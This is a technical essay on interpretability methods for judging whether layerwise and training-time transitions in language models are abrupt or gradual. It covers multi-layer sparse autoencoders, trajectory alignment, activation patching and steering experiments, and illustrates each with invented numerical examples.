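Even without reversals, a small late change can add a lot of variance. If a token completes 95% of its change in one layer and the remaining 5% fifteen layers later, its variance is 10.7, about twice that of a token in Set C. Plotting some individual trajectories would show whether a large within-token variance comes from gradual climbs or from small changes far from the main one.

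### One dictionary for every layer

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar decomposition to real models. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study the contents of the residual stream rather than predictions.

A sparse autoencoder approximates each residual-stream vector by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary, each scaled by a strength. It calculates a strength for every direction, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers call each strength a latent, and a latent is active when it is above zero. They train the autoencoder to rebuild the vectors as accurately as possible, hoping that each latent will correspond to a recognisable concept.

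Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, which makes it hard to identify automatically which latent at layer 10 corresponds to a given latent at layer 9. Lawson and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example, so they could follow the same latent through the whole model. They did this mainly for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, training on a billion tokens of text. In the main experiments k was 32, and the dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 for the smallest model. The autoencoders left 8–11% of the variance in the Pythia vectors unexplained, which is comparable to single-layer autoencoders.

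Because the residual stream carries forward what each layer writes, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they calculated how each latent's activation at a token was distributed over the layers. If h(j, t, ℓ) is the activation of latent j at token t and layer ℓ, then the share at that layer is

h(j, t, ℓ) / Σ h(j, t, ℓ′), with the sum taken over all layers ℓ′.

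This distribution describes the activation itself, not its increases. A latent that switched on at layer 5 of 24 and stayed on would have a wide distribution, even though it changed in only one layer. A narrow distribution means the latent switches on and then off within a few layers. Decreases are not a problem here, because activations are never negative.

On 10 million test tokens, Lawson and colleagues compared the variance of this distribution at three levels:

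- **All latents and tokens together.** This is the total variance.
- **One latent, pooled over the tokens that activate it.** On average, this was 54–88% of the total, depending on the model, and it broadly increased with model size. It would be zero if every latent belonged to a single layer.
- **One latent at one token.** On average, this was only about 1–10% of the latent's pooled variance.

About 90–99% of a latent's pooled variance came from differences between tokens. For a single token, the latent is usually active over far fewer layers than a plot of its average activation against layer suggests. The plot shows a broad hump, which might lead a reader to conclude that the model represents the concept across many layers.

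### Ten times or a hundred times

According to the paper's abstract, the variance is "about two orders of magnitude greater" when pooled over tokens than for a single token. That is a factor of about 100, but the figures in the results imply anything from 10 to 100.

The appendix relates the two quantities using the law of total variance. A latent's pooled variance is its average single-token variance plus the variance of its mean layer across tokens. Dividing the pooled variance by the average single-token variance gives the factor, so a single-token share of 1% gives a factor of 100 and a share of 10% gives a factor of 10. The abstract's figure fits the lower end of the range. In standard deviations, which are in layers, the pooled distribution is about 3 to 10 times as wide.

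In a deep model, even a small percentage can correspond to a spread of several layers. In a 24-layer model, a latent that is equally active at every layer when pooled over tokens has a variance of about 48. If the single-token variance is 1% of that, its standard deviation is 0.7 layers, and the latent is active at little more than one layer. If it is 10%, the standard deviation is 2.2 layers, about the same as for a latent equally active at seven or eight successive layers. The 10% figure could also come from a mixture in which most tokens activate the latent at one layer and a few activate it at many.

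Lawson and colleagues therefore need evidence beyond the ratio to show that activity is mostly confined to one layer. Their heatmaps for a single prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", provide some, since most of the latents active on that prompt appear at only one layer.

### The cut-off at k latents

Keeping only the k strongest latents is itself a cut-off that can make a gradual change look brief. Suppose a latent's strength over nine layers is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, while the 32nd-strongest of the other latents is always at 4.5. With k = 32, the autoencoder records the latent only at the fifth layer. Its variance is 4 before the cut-off and 0 after it. As with top-1 agreement, the result depends on how strong the other latents are, so a latent can also go unrecorded because others have grown stronger.

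Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders with k from 16 to 512. As k increased, latents were active at more layers, up to a point, and their activity tended to be more evenly distributed. The cut-off therefore affects how wide the activity looks, but these measurements pool over tokens, so they don't isolate its effect on a single token. A more direct test would be to record each latent's strength before the cut-off and calculate the single-token variance from those values.

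Increasing k also changes which latents the autoencoder learns, so it is not a complete solution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find in *Sparse but Wrong* that an autoencoder mixes separate features if it has too few or too many active latents per token. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few.

### When the same content changes direction

A latent can also switch off because the model starts to represent the same content in a different direction. The autoencoder may then assign that content to another latent, so information that persists for ten layers would look like several pieces of information that each last only a few.

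Representations do drift in this way, at least as measured with a dictionary trained on one layer. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) took an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and applied it unchanged to other layers. The autoencoder left 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 25% at layer 9 and 77% at layer 4. At layer 10 the error was 138% of the variance, which is worse than always guessing the average vector. Some of this could come from changes in the vectors' size rather than their direction.

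Drift may be weaker for some kinds of content. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual stream features stayed relatively unchanged across layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the features that best kept their direction from one layer to the next were overwhelmingly tied to a single token, such as the name "Cruz".

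Lawson and colleagues looked for duplicate latents by measuring how similar the dictionary's directions were to each other. For comparison, they did the same with random directions and with sets of deliberately made noisy copies. The real dictionary had far fewer very similar pairs than the copies did, so the autoencoder is unlikely to have learned many near-identical latents for different layers. But if drift changes a direction substantially, the old and new latents won't be similar, and this check will miss them. It would help to look for pairs in which one latent regularly switches off just as another switches on at the same token.

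Sharing one dictionary between layers can also cause the opposite error. The same direction might represent one thing early in the model and something unrelated later. The latent would then be active at different layers for different tokens only because it responded to two kinds of content. Comparing the texts that activate a latent at early and late layers would show how often this happens.

### What the tuned lens changed

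To reduce the effect of drift, Lawson and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, passing each layer's vector through a tuned lens before the autoencoder. They expected this to make latents active at more layers.

Activity for single tokens did spread over more layers, though the heatmaps showed only a modest difference. This suggests that drift had made some latents appear to span fewer layers than the content they represent. Part of the rise in the single-token ratio could simply reflect a change in its denominator, the pooled variance.

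Pooled over tokens, by contrast, one latent's variance fell to 37–41% of the total, so latents were more closely tied to particular layers than before. The widths of this range and the earlier 54–88% are not comparable, because the first comes from varying the number of latents and the second from comparing models. Together, the two changes narrow the gap between pooled and single-token activity but do not close it, and Lawson and colleagues describe their findings as qualitatively similar.

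The tuned lens corrects drift only partly, because its training aligns what matters for the final prediction, and other content could still drift. Lawson and colleagues call drift a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with sparse autoencoders.

### Other dictionaries give other widths

How long a latent seems to last also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) studied crosscoders, which read several layers at once and rebuild them all from a single set of latents. They removed one layer at a time from the input and measured how much each latent changed. Their score for each latent is the sum of these changes divided by the largest. With eight layers, it ranges from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all matter equally.

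Latents in standard crosscoders scored about 2 on average. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled this score by linking the dictionary's weights across layers and randomly hiding layers during training. The broadest latents responded to concepts such as US states and cities, and the narrowest to digits or punctuation. Hiding layers penalises latents that depend on only one layer, so the increase in width partly reflects what the training rewarded. But the experiment shows that a narrow latent in a standard dictionary is weak evidence that the model holds the information only briefly.

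The spread between tokens also depends on the method. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on one vector per token, taken from whichever layer seemed to matter most for predicting the next token. For 87 of the 100 latents they examined, the tokens that activated the latent most strongly all had vectors from the same layer, whereas Lawson and colleagues found that a typical latent's activity was widely spread.

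The two results may be compatible. Lawson and colleagues give equal weight to every token that activates a latent, however weakly, so faint activations at unusual layers could account for much of the spread they report. Repeating their calculation on only the strongest activations would test this. Zeng and colleagues' method cannot measure within-token width, because it selects one layer per token.

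Dictionaries trained on changes between layers would be closer to the decomposition at the start of this section, which uses increases. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts the residual stream at each chosen layer from the previous chosen layer, then trains an autoencoder only on what the prediction misses. If drift is a simple linear change of coordinates, the prediction can account for it, leaving the autoencoder mostly new content to learn. But this method trains a separate dictionary for each layer, so researchers would again have to match latents between layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) finds that how good these matches are also depends on how many latents are active.

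## Aligning single trajectories before averaging

The within-token variance gives the width of a typical change but not its shape. To see the shape, a researcher can shift the trajectories so that the changes line up, and then average them:

1. Find each token's transition layer, c(i), under a stated rule.
2. Renumber the layers by their distance from it, d = ℓ − c(i), so that every token changes at d = 0.
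3. Average the scores at each distance to get the aligned average.
4. Compare its width with that of the ordinary average over the same tokens.

If the rise is much narrower in the aligned average than in the ordinary one, most of the ordinary curve's width came from tokens changing at different layers. In the three invented sets, a token's transition layer is the first at which its score reaches 0.5. Aligning Set A reduces the standard deviation of the rise from 4.6 layers to zero, because every token jumps in a single layer. Set C drops from 5.1 layers to 2.3, the standard deviation of a single eight-layer climb. Set B stays at 4.6 because its tokens already change together.

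The two ends of an aligned average are computed from different tokens. A token that changes at layer 30 of 32 has only two later layers, so it contributes nothing at d = 3 or beyond. The right end of the curve therefore includes only tokens that changed early, and the left end includes only tokens that changed late. Researchers should report how many tokens contribute at each distance.

Aligning trajectories removes differences in timing but not in shape. If half the tokens jump in one layer and the other half climb across sixteen layers, the aligned average is a slope with a large step in the middle, a shape found in neither group.

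Psychologists have long used a version of this method called the backward learning curve, which K. J. Hayes introduced in 1953. The researcher lines up learners at the point where each meets a criterion, such as ten correct answers in a row, rather than at their first trial, and averages backwards from there. The criterion can itself create a jump, because the ten answers in the run are correct by definition, and the answer just before the first such run must be wrong, or the run would have started earlier. The aligned curve therefore rises from 0% to 100% at that point, however gradually people learned. To judge whether learning was gradual, researchers need to check whether accuracy was already rising well before the run.

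### Tokens aligned by learning time

The fullest recent use of alignment is Wang and colleagues' study of token learning, which concerns training time rather than depth. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set at checkpoints throughout training. They then fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss curve and took its centre as the token's learning time. Because losses are noisy and sometimes rise, they also allowed rising sigmoids, which could represent forgetting.

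They sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and averaged the slopes of the fitted curves within each group. Once centred, the 40 averages had very similar shapes. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the learning times followed a heavy-tailed distribution close to a power law.

They then reconstructed the slope of the overall loss curve by convolving the average shape with the distribution of learning times, and the result closely matched the measured slope. They found the same in sweeps of 50 training runs with different amounts of data and 60 with different model sizes. In four tests that varied the training text and tokenizer for models with 19 million parameters, the reconstruction had an R² of 0.955 to 0.988.

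Their most direct test used invented arithmetic problems, which let them control how often each level of difficulty appeared. When all ten levels were equally common, the overall loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The loss on individual problems still fell in localised drops, with easy problems learned first. Changing the distribution of difficulty therefore changed the overall curve, which supports the claim that the distribution of learning times shapes it.

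In the same task, the size and sharpness of a drop did not depend strongly on when it happened, so the convolution's assumption that all drops have the same shape was reasonable.

### How much the shared shape shows

Across the 40 groups, tokens learned late change, on average, much like tokens learned early. Each group's shape is itself an average, so tokens within a group may still differ from one another.

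The same limit applies to a comparison across seven kinds of text. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each kind's average shape and the overall average shape, where 1 means the shapes are identical. Every value was at least 0.999, which is a close match, since two logistic pulses score about 0.91 if one is twice as wide as the other. But the median sharpness of single tokens varied more, from 16% below the overall median for English knowledge text to 14% above it for code.

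The good reconstruction is also weak evidence about the shape of single changes, because almost any narrow shape gives nearly the same total when learning times are spread over a much longer period than any one drop lasts. Wang and colleagues treat the exact shape as secondary.

Their case for sudden learning therefore depends mainly on the trajectories of single tokens. The trajectories they plot show a plateau, a drop and another plateau, so they reject the idea that each token's loss follows a power law. However, they selected 50 "high-signal" examples for the largest set of plots, and these probably show clearer drops than most tokens do.

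A sigmoid fit alone cannot show that a token's loss fell abruptly, because it returns a centre for any falling curve, including a steady decline. A fairer test would fit several shapes to each token's loss curve, such as a sigmoid, a straight ramp and a power law, and compare how well they predict the loss at checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues have released loss trajectories for a million tokens, so other researchers could run this test.

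The choice of time axis also affects how abrupt learning looks. Suppose two tokens each take 2,000 steps to learn, one from step 3,000 to 5,000 and the other from step 99,000 to 101,000. On a linear axis, the drops are equally wide. On a logarithmic axis, the later drop looks much steeper, because it covers only a 1.02-fold increase in training, compared with 1.7-fold for the first. If tokens learned at very different times have curves of the same shape when plotted against training steps, as Wang and colleagues report, their curves can't also have the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of steps. Aligning the curves on each axis separately would show which gives the closer match. Using layer number as the axis avoids most of this problem within one model, but comparisons between models are still affected, since one layer is 8% of a 12-layer model and 2% of a 48-layer one.

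Wang and colleagues also used learning times to speed up training. They estimated these times for a billion candidate tokens with a 290-million-parameter model, then favoured text with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they continued training from step 2,000 on this mixture, validation loss fell 11% faster than on the original mixture.

This gain shows that learning times carry useful information, but it could occur even if the model learned tokens gradually, as long as the fitted centres showed when most of the improvement happened. In a second experiment, the researchers used power laws instead of sigmoids to predict the future loss of whole text samples and got a speedup of about 1.12-fold.

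### Tokens that change more than once

Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark had already proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that smooth scaling could come from a network learning many discrete skills separately. If some skills are needed far more often than others and the network learns the common ones first, the total loss can fall smoothly. They demonstrated this by training a small network on synthetic data with many separate tasks of unequal frequency.

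Michaud and colleagues also identified a problem for any method that gives each token a single transition. Predicting one token may require several skills, and its loss may drop once for each. They called such cases polygenic, after traits that depend on several genes. If a researcher aligns the loss curves of these tokens at one drop, the other drops remain scattered, and averaging blurs them into a slope on either side of the step.

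Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate these drops. During training, a model's weights move through a space with one dimension per weight. For each example x, their method, POLCA, estimates how much of the change in loss comes from movement along a chosen direction b:

change along b ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

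plus a correction for curvature. The directions are mostly ones in which the loss curves steeply at some point in training. Kangaslahti and colleagues add up the changes over time to get one trajectory per example and direction, then group examples with similar trajectories.

They tested this on a three-layer model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their total loss largely separated the digit positions but did not isolate sums that involve carrying a 1. Only 51% of digits in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. Carrying is a property of the sum rather than of the trajectory, so this is good evidence that the groups are meaningful, although the best of many groups will look better than a typical one. In a three-layer model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting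 "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The evidence that these changes are abrupt is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a breakthrough at the point of greatest acceleration, and call it hidden if, on average over the group, this comes after the overall loss has levelled off. By this rule, 35.5% of the POLCA groups in the addition task had a hidden breakthrough, while none of the groups based on total loss did. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, even a gradual or noisy one, so the count says more about when the changes happened than about how sharp they were. (As written, the formula also marks the end of a fall in loss rather than its start.)

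A layerwise trajectory could have more than one transition, leaving no single layer to align on. If a token's logit margin rises at layer 8 and again at layer 20, a sigmoid fit may place the centre between them, where the margin doesn't rise.

### How alignment can create a step

Alignment can make noisy ramps look like steps. Suppose every token's true score rises by 0.05 per layer, from 0 to 1 over 20 layers. Each measurement has an error of +0.2 or −0.2, with equal probability and independently at each layer. We align the tokens at the first layer where the measured score reaches 0.5, then compute one average from the measurements used for alignment and another from a fresh set with new errors.

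| Distance from crossing | Average of the same measurements | Average of fresh measurements |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first average is flat, jumps by 0.35 (seven times the true rise per layer), and then falls back. The jump appears because a token usually crosses the threshold at a layer where the measurement error is positive, often just after layers where it is negative. With fresh measurements, the errors cancel and the average shows the true ramp.

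The rule also creates a false spread between tokens. All the tokens have the same true ramp, yet their crossings have a standard deviation of about 1.4 layers.

Measuring the same tokens again doesn't help if the irregularities belong to the trajectory itself. This case is closer to a transformer, where each layer adds to what came before. Suppose each layer adds either 0 or 0.1 to a token's score, with equal probability. The average rise is 0.05 per layer, but a score can only reach 0.5 at a layer that adds 0.1. The aligned average therefore rises twice as fast at d = 0 as at the layers around it, even though every layer follows the same rule.

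Aligning trajectories at their largest one-layer change makes this worse. If the contributions of 32 layers are independent draws from an exponential distribution, the largest is about four times the average. The aligned average would then show a steep step even though every layer's contribution comes from the same distribution.

Errors in locating the transition can also make an abrupt change look gradual. If each token jumps in one layer but the estimated transition layers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 layers, the aligned average will look like a gradual rise with the same standard deviation. Since alignment can also make gradual changes look sharp, the shape of the aligned average doesn't reliably show how abruptly single tokens change.

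### A dispute over single neurons

Neuroscientists have tried to settle a similar question by fitting rival models to single trials. When monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) ramps up or down before the choice. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the spikes of 40 such neurons. In one, the firing rate drifts noisily towards a limit, and in the other it jumps once, at a time that varies between trials. The jump model fitted 31 of the neurons better. When the researchers aligned the trials at the inferred jumps, the average rates were almost flat before and after them. But they cautioned that these plots alone could not rule out ramps, and relied on the model comparison for that.

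Two critiques soon disputed that comparison. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, objected that the jumps could happen at any time while the ramps had to start at a fixed time. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, pointed out that the ramping model also let falling rates sink almost to zero, whereas the real neurons levelled off at around 10 spikes per second. They simulated ramping neurons and analysed them with the original code, which correctly favoured ramps in all but one data set. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same ramping neurons, the code strongly favoured jumps. Latimer, Yates and colleagues, in *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, replied that the first critique addressed extrapolations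 they had not made. More recently, *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* used simultaneous recordings from many LIP neurons and found evidence for gradual dynamics on single trials, which the journal's editors judged convincing. However, this result concerns the population, and Latimer and colleagues had noted that a population could ramp even if each of its neurons jumped, at different times within the same trial.

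### Checks for aligned layerwise curves

Single trajectories are easier to measure in transformers than in neurons, because researchers can read a model's score at each layer directly and it is practically the same on every run, whereas spikes give only a noisy indication of a neuron's underlying firing rate. Researchers can still make the mistake of comparing a flexible model of steps with a rigid model of ramps. The following checks are suggestions, not an established protocol for layerwise curves.

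A researcher needs two versions of each trajectory, one to locate the transition and another to measure its width. One option is to find the transition layer with one wording of a prompt, then measure the width with another wording that leads to the same next token. Running the same wording twice won't provide two versions. If the rewording moves the true transition, the aligned average will make the transition look too wide, so a narrow transition in that average is stronger evidence of abrupt change. For trajectories over training time, runs with different random seeds could provide the two versions. Wang and colleagues plot some tokens from three such runs, and the drops come at similar times.

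The researcher should also find transition layers in simulated ramps, then align and average the ramps in the same way as the real trajectories. Each ramp is a straight line from a real token's starting score to its final score, with added irregularities like those measured in the real trajectories at layers well away from the main change. These irregularities should carry over from layer to layer, as they do in a transformer. The real tokens provide evidence of abrupt change only if their aligned curve is clearly steeper than the simulated one.

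A researcher can also fit several competing shapes to each token's trajectory: a one-layer jump, a sigmoid, two separate jumps, and a ramp that can start and stop at any layer and level off at any score. Scoring each fit on layers left out of it would keep shapes from being favored just for having more parameters. With only 32 layers per token, many tokens will have competing shapes that fit about equally well, and researchers should report those tokens as undecided instead of assigning each to the shape that fits slightly better.

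Before trusting the results, researchers should generate artificial trajectories from each shape and check that the comparison correctly identifies which shape produced each one. Zylberberg and Shadlen's simulation shows why the artificial trajectories need realistic details, such as the background firing that the original test left out.

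## Testing a transition by intervention, prompt by prompt

Fitting a step to a token's trajectory shows how a measurement changes, but the model might not use what the researcher measured. A lens can find an answer at layer 15 that later layers don't use or that they recompute. Researchers test whether the state at a layer affects the output by changing that state and running the rest of the model.

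Activation patching does this in four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the last token's residual stream after layer ℓ.
2. Run the model on a target prompt with a different answer.
3. After layer ℓ, replace the last token's vector with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the output.

The target prompt's other tokens keep their own vectors, so later layers can still draw on them through attention. If the model gives the target's answer, the later layers have recovered it from those tokens. If it gives the source's answer, the copied state already contained enough information to determine the output. Repeating the procedure at every layer identifies a switch layer for each pair of prompts, the first layer at which the model gives the source's answer.

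A patch before the first layer changes nothing if both prompts end in the same token. A patch after the last layer always produces the source's output, because no layers remain to change it. Every such pair must therefore switch to the source's output at some depth, so only the depth and abruptness of the switch can be informative about the model.

### What a patching curve averages

Researchers often plot the percentage of prompt pairs whose answer changes against the patched layer. Each pair scores 1 if it gives the source's answer and 0 otherwise, and the curve averages these scores. A rise from 10% to 90% between layers 15 and 18 means at least 80% of pairs switch between those layers. But as with top-1 agreement, each pair's score jumps from 0 to 1 even if the evidence builds up gradually, so the curve shows only how much the switching layer varies between pairs.

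The layer where the transition happens is likely to vary somewhat between different kinds of prompts. *Recall and regurgitation in GPT2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares prompts that GPT-2 XL can complete with a common phrase and prompts that require it to recall a fact. In both cases attention moves the relevant information from earlier tokens to the last one, but the average layer where this happens is different. Averaging a patching curve over both kinds of prompts would spread its rise over more layers.

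### Sentiment labels in answer to exam questions

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses patching to test a claim about tasks with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues gave models four worked examples followed by a question, and used the tuned lens to track the mean rank of the valid answers at each layer. The valid answers were A, B, C and D on MMLU, and "positive" and "negative" on SST, a sentiment task.

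In Pythia-6.9B, the options moved into the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model. After that, the leading option on MMLU kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call the first part option-collection and the second option-reasoning. The early improvement in mean rank doesn't show that most prompts followed this pattern, because a few prompts with very poor ranks can dominate the mean.

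They place the transition at the first layer where all the top-ranked tokens are valid options. For MMLU, the top four tokens must be the four answer letters, and for sentiment, the top two must be the two labels.

In the patching test, Gupta and colleagues copied states from sentiment prompts into MMLU prompts and counted how often the output was an MMLU letter, a sentiment label or neither. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but it answered the exam question with a sentiment label when they patched beyond the transition layers. This result does not rely on the lens, yet the switch came at about the depth that the lens rule had predicted on average. They conclude that the experiment "clearly demonstrates the presence of a two-phase answering algorithm".

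The experiment is good evidence that by the transition layers the last token's state determines which set of answers the model will use. It is weaker evidence that the model chooses within that set afterwards, because the plot counts "positive" and "negative" together. Counting them separately would show whether the copied state already holds the information needed to choose. In the MMLU prompt, the model can no longer attend to the text whose sentiment it was judging, so if it still needed that text, it would have to fall back on a default such as "positive". If patches from negative examples reliably produced "negative", the copied state must already have held that information.

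The rule for finding the transition also resembles exact match, because it requires every option to be in place. If three letters reach the top four at layer 14 and the fourth does so at layer 22, the rule puts the transition at layer 22. Something like this happened in Llama 3 8B, the only one of the four models where the rule failed to predict the switch under patching. Three of the four letters reached the top ranks much earlier than the full set, and sometimes a lower-case letter took one of the places. In one sentiment prompt, "positive" ranked first at layer 19, but "neutral", which wasn't a valid option, ranked second at layer 28.

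In the other three models, the average transition measured with the lens matches the one measured by patching. The averages could match even if the prompts that change late under the lens were not the ones that switch late under patching.

### What switch layers and margins would add

One could check whether the lens tracks the same process as the patches by recording the switch layer of each source-target pair. If it does, MMLU prompts with later lens transitions should also have later switch layers. Because the switch layer depends on the source as well as the target, each target would need patches from several sources.

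Switch layers still can't show how abruptly a single pair changes. To measure that, a researcher could record a logit margin after each patch, defined as the highest logit among the four letters minus the higher logit of the two sentiment labels. The table shows two invented pairs.

| Patched layer | Margin, gradual pair | Margin, abrupt pair | Type of answer in both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 7 | Letter |
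| 14 | 3 | 7 | Letter |
| 15 | 1 | 7 | Letter |
| 16 | −1 | −7 | Sentiment label |
| 17 | −3 | −7 | Sentiment label |
| 19 | −7 | −7 | Sentiment label |

A thousand copies of either pair would give the same percentage plot, with a jump from 0% to 100% at layer 16. Only the margins show that one pair takes seven layers to change and the other takes one. The margins also come from the model's final output, so they avoid the errors that a lens can introduce at middle layers.

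An abrupt change in the margin could still come from the layers after the patch, which might amplify a small difference in the copied state. To test for this, a researcher could stay at one layer and mix the two states in varying proportions:

h = (1 − a) · h(target) + a · h(source), with a between 0 and 1.

If the margin changes steadily with a, the later layers are not creating the jump. If it flips within a narrow range of a, the later layers act as a threshold, so a state that drifts slowly from layer to layer could produce an abrupt switch under patching.

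### Injecting a settled prediction

Lioubashevski and colleagues used a form of patching to argue that the transitions are abrupt. They propose that the state at the saturation layer carries a signal that the top token is settled and the model can move on to the second, and that this signal stays on once it appears.

Their example uses two tokens from the same text, "wanted" and "the". GPT-2 XL's final prediction is "artist" after both, but the prediction saturates at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". They copied the output of layer 25 at "wanted" into the input of layer 26 at "the". If the copied state carries the signal, the prediction after "the" should saturate at layer 26.

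They repeated this with 200 pairs of tokens. The tokens in each pair were at most 40 positions apart, had the same final prediction and saturated at least 10 layers apart. For each pair they made 11 runs, injecting states from five layers before the earlier saturation layer to five layers after it. States from before saturation "almost never" caused saturation at the injected layer, while states from the saturation layer or later did so in "a high percentage of cases". They compare the change to a step function and argue that such sharp transitions challenge the view that each layer refines the prediction a little.

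An image model showed a similar pattern. In the speech model Whisper, the effect was less like a switch because it kept growing in the layers after saturation.

The plot aligns all the pairs at the saturation layer, so differences in timing can't blur it as they can in the sentiment experiment. However, saturation is defined by which token ranks first, so both the alignment and the outcome depend on a cut-off. If the state comes from the saturation layer, "artist" already ranks first and the next layer only has to keep it there, but if it comes from the layer before, the next layer has to move "artist" into first place.

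A gradual process can therefore produce the same step. Suppose that at "wanted", the logit of "artist" minus the highest other logit rises by 1 per layer, from −0.5 at layer 24 to 0.5 at layer 25. At "the", this margin rises by only 0.4 per layer and first becomes positive at layer 40. Suppose also that an injected state keeps its margin and then gains 0.4 at each layer.

| Layer the state comes from | Its margin | Margin after the injected layer | New saturation layer | Saturates at the injected layer? |
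|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −2.5 | −2.1 | 29 | No |
| 23 | −1.5 | −1.1 | 27 | No |
| 24 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 26 | No |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 26 | Yes |
| 26 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 27 | Yes |

If all 200 pairs behaved like this, the percentage would jump from 0% to 100% between the states from layers 24 and 25, even though no layer in the example contains a signal or does anything different from its neighbours. The new saturation layer does show the gradual process, because it comes later the further the injected state was from saturation. Plotting that layer for each pair would be more informative than recording whether it equals the injected layer.

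Reversals offer a more direct test of the proposed signal. When a token loses first place and later regains it, a researcher could inject a state from its first, temporary lead. This state should rarely cause saturation if the model needs a signal that the choice is settled, but should often cause it if a large enough margin is sufficient. Matching the margins of the settled and unsettled states would help, since temporary leads are probably smaller. The researchers could also run the injection on an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL, as they did for ordered saturation.

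### A sharp transition in calendar arithmetic

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) report a "sharp depth-wise transition" from processing context to forming a prediction. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is". Combining twelve intervals with twelve starting months gave 144 prompts. The models answered 95%, 85% and 70% of them correctly, respectively.

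They added a vector to a state instead of copying one. To change the starting month from March to July, they subtracted the average state of "March" tokens at a layer from the average state of "July" tokens and added the difference to the month token's state. In the example above, this should move the answer from May to September. They also intervened at the last token, using the difference between its average state on prompts where the model predicted one month and its average state on prompts where it predicted another. In both cases they measured how far the intervention moved the logit margin towards the new answer.

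Changing the starting month or the interval had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the last token had most of its effect in roughly the last third. Haim and McNamee mark one phase-change point for each model.

They show this transition only for averages. Each curve shows the change in the margin at each layer, averaged over prompts and the months they steered towards. With 144 prompts and 11 other months, a single point can summarise nearly 1,600 interventions. In their limitations section, they note an emphasis on "representations averaged across contexts".

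These averages are more informative about single prompts than the sentiment percentages are. The margin has no cut-off, so counting answers can't produce a steep curve. The prompts also share one template, which probably keeps the spread between them small. But as with KL divergence, a few prompts with very large effects could dominate the average. Dividing each prompt's effects by its largest effect before averaging would prevent this.

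The architecture also guarantees that the effects of the two kinds of intervention will cross over. After the last attention step, a change to the month token can't reach the last token, so its effect must fall to zero. A change to the last token after the final layer acts directly on the scores. Since the crossover has to happen, only its depth and steepness are informative.

The intervention, like the plot, averages over prompts. Suppose half the prompts have formed an answer by layer 20, while the last-token states of the other half contain nothing about it. The average difference between the states for two answers will then be about half as large as it is among the prompts that have formed one. Adding this difference as a vector will have too weak an effect even on those prompts. The vector grows as more prompts form answers, and this is partly why the curve rises. Copying states between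 individual prompts would avoid this.

Around the crossover, both interventions may have some effect on average. That could happen because every prompt is sensitive to both for a few layers, or because some prompts have passed the transition and others haven't. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could record, for each prompt, the layer where the effect of changing the month falls below half its maximum and the layer where the effect of changing the last token rises above half its maximum.

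The result also depends on the type of intervention. When Haim and McNamee changed only a state's direction, intervening on the last token still worked in the late layers, but intervening on the inputs failed at every layer, so this version of the experiment shows a late phase of sensitivity to the prediction without an early phase of sensitivity to the inputs. Changing only the state's length failed everywhere.

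Some of their other evidence shows gradual change. They compared the final-token states of 1,000 Wikipedia sequences that all ended in a full stop. At each layer, they correlated the distance between two states with the difference between the model's final predictions, and this correlation increased gradually with depth. For tokens that differed between sequences, the correlation between the angle separating two states and the difference in predictions became clearly positive only in the late phase. Both correlations are calculated across many pairs of tokens, so they can't show how abruptly any one token's state changes.
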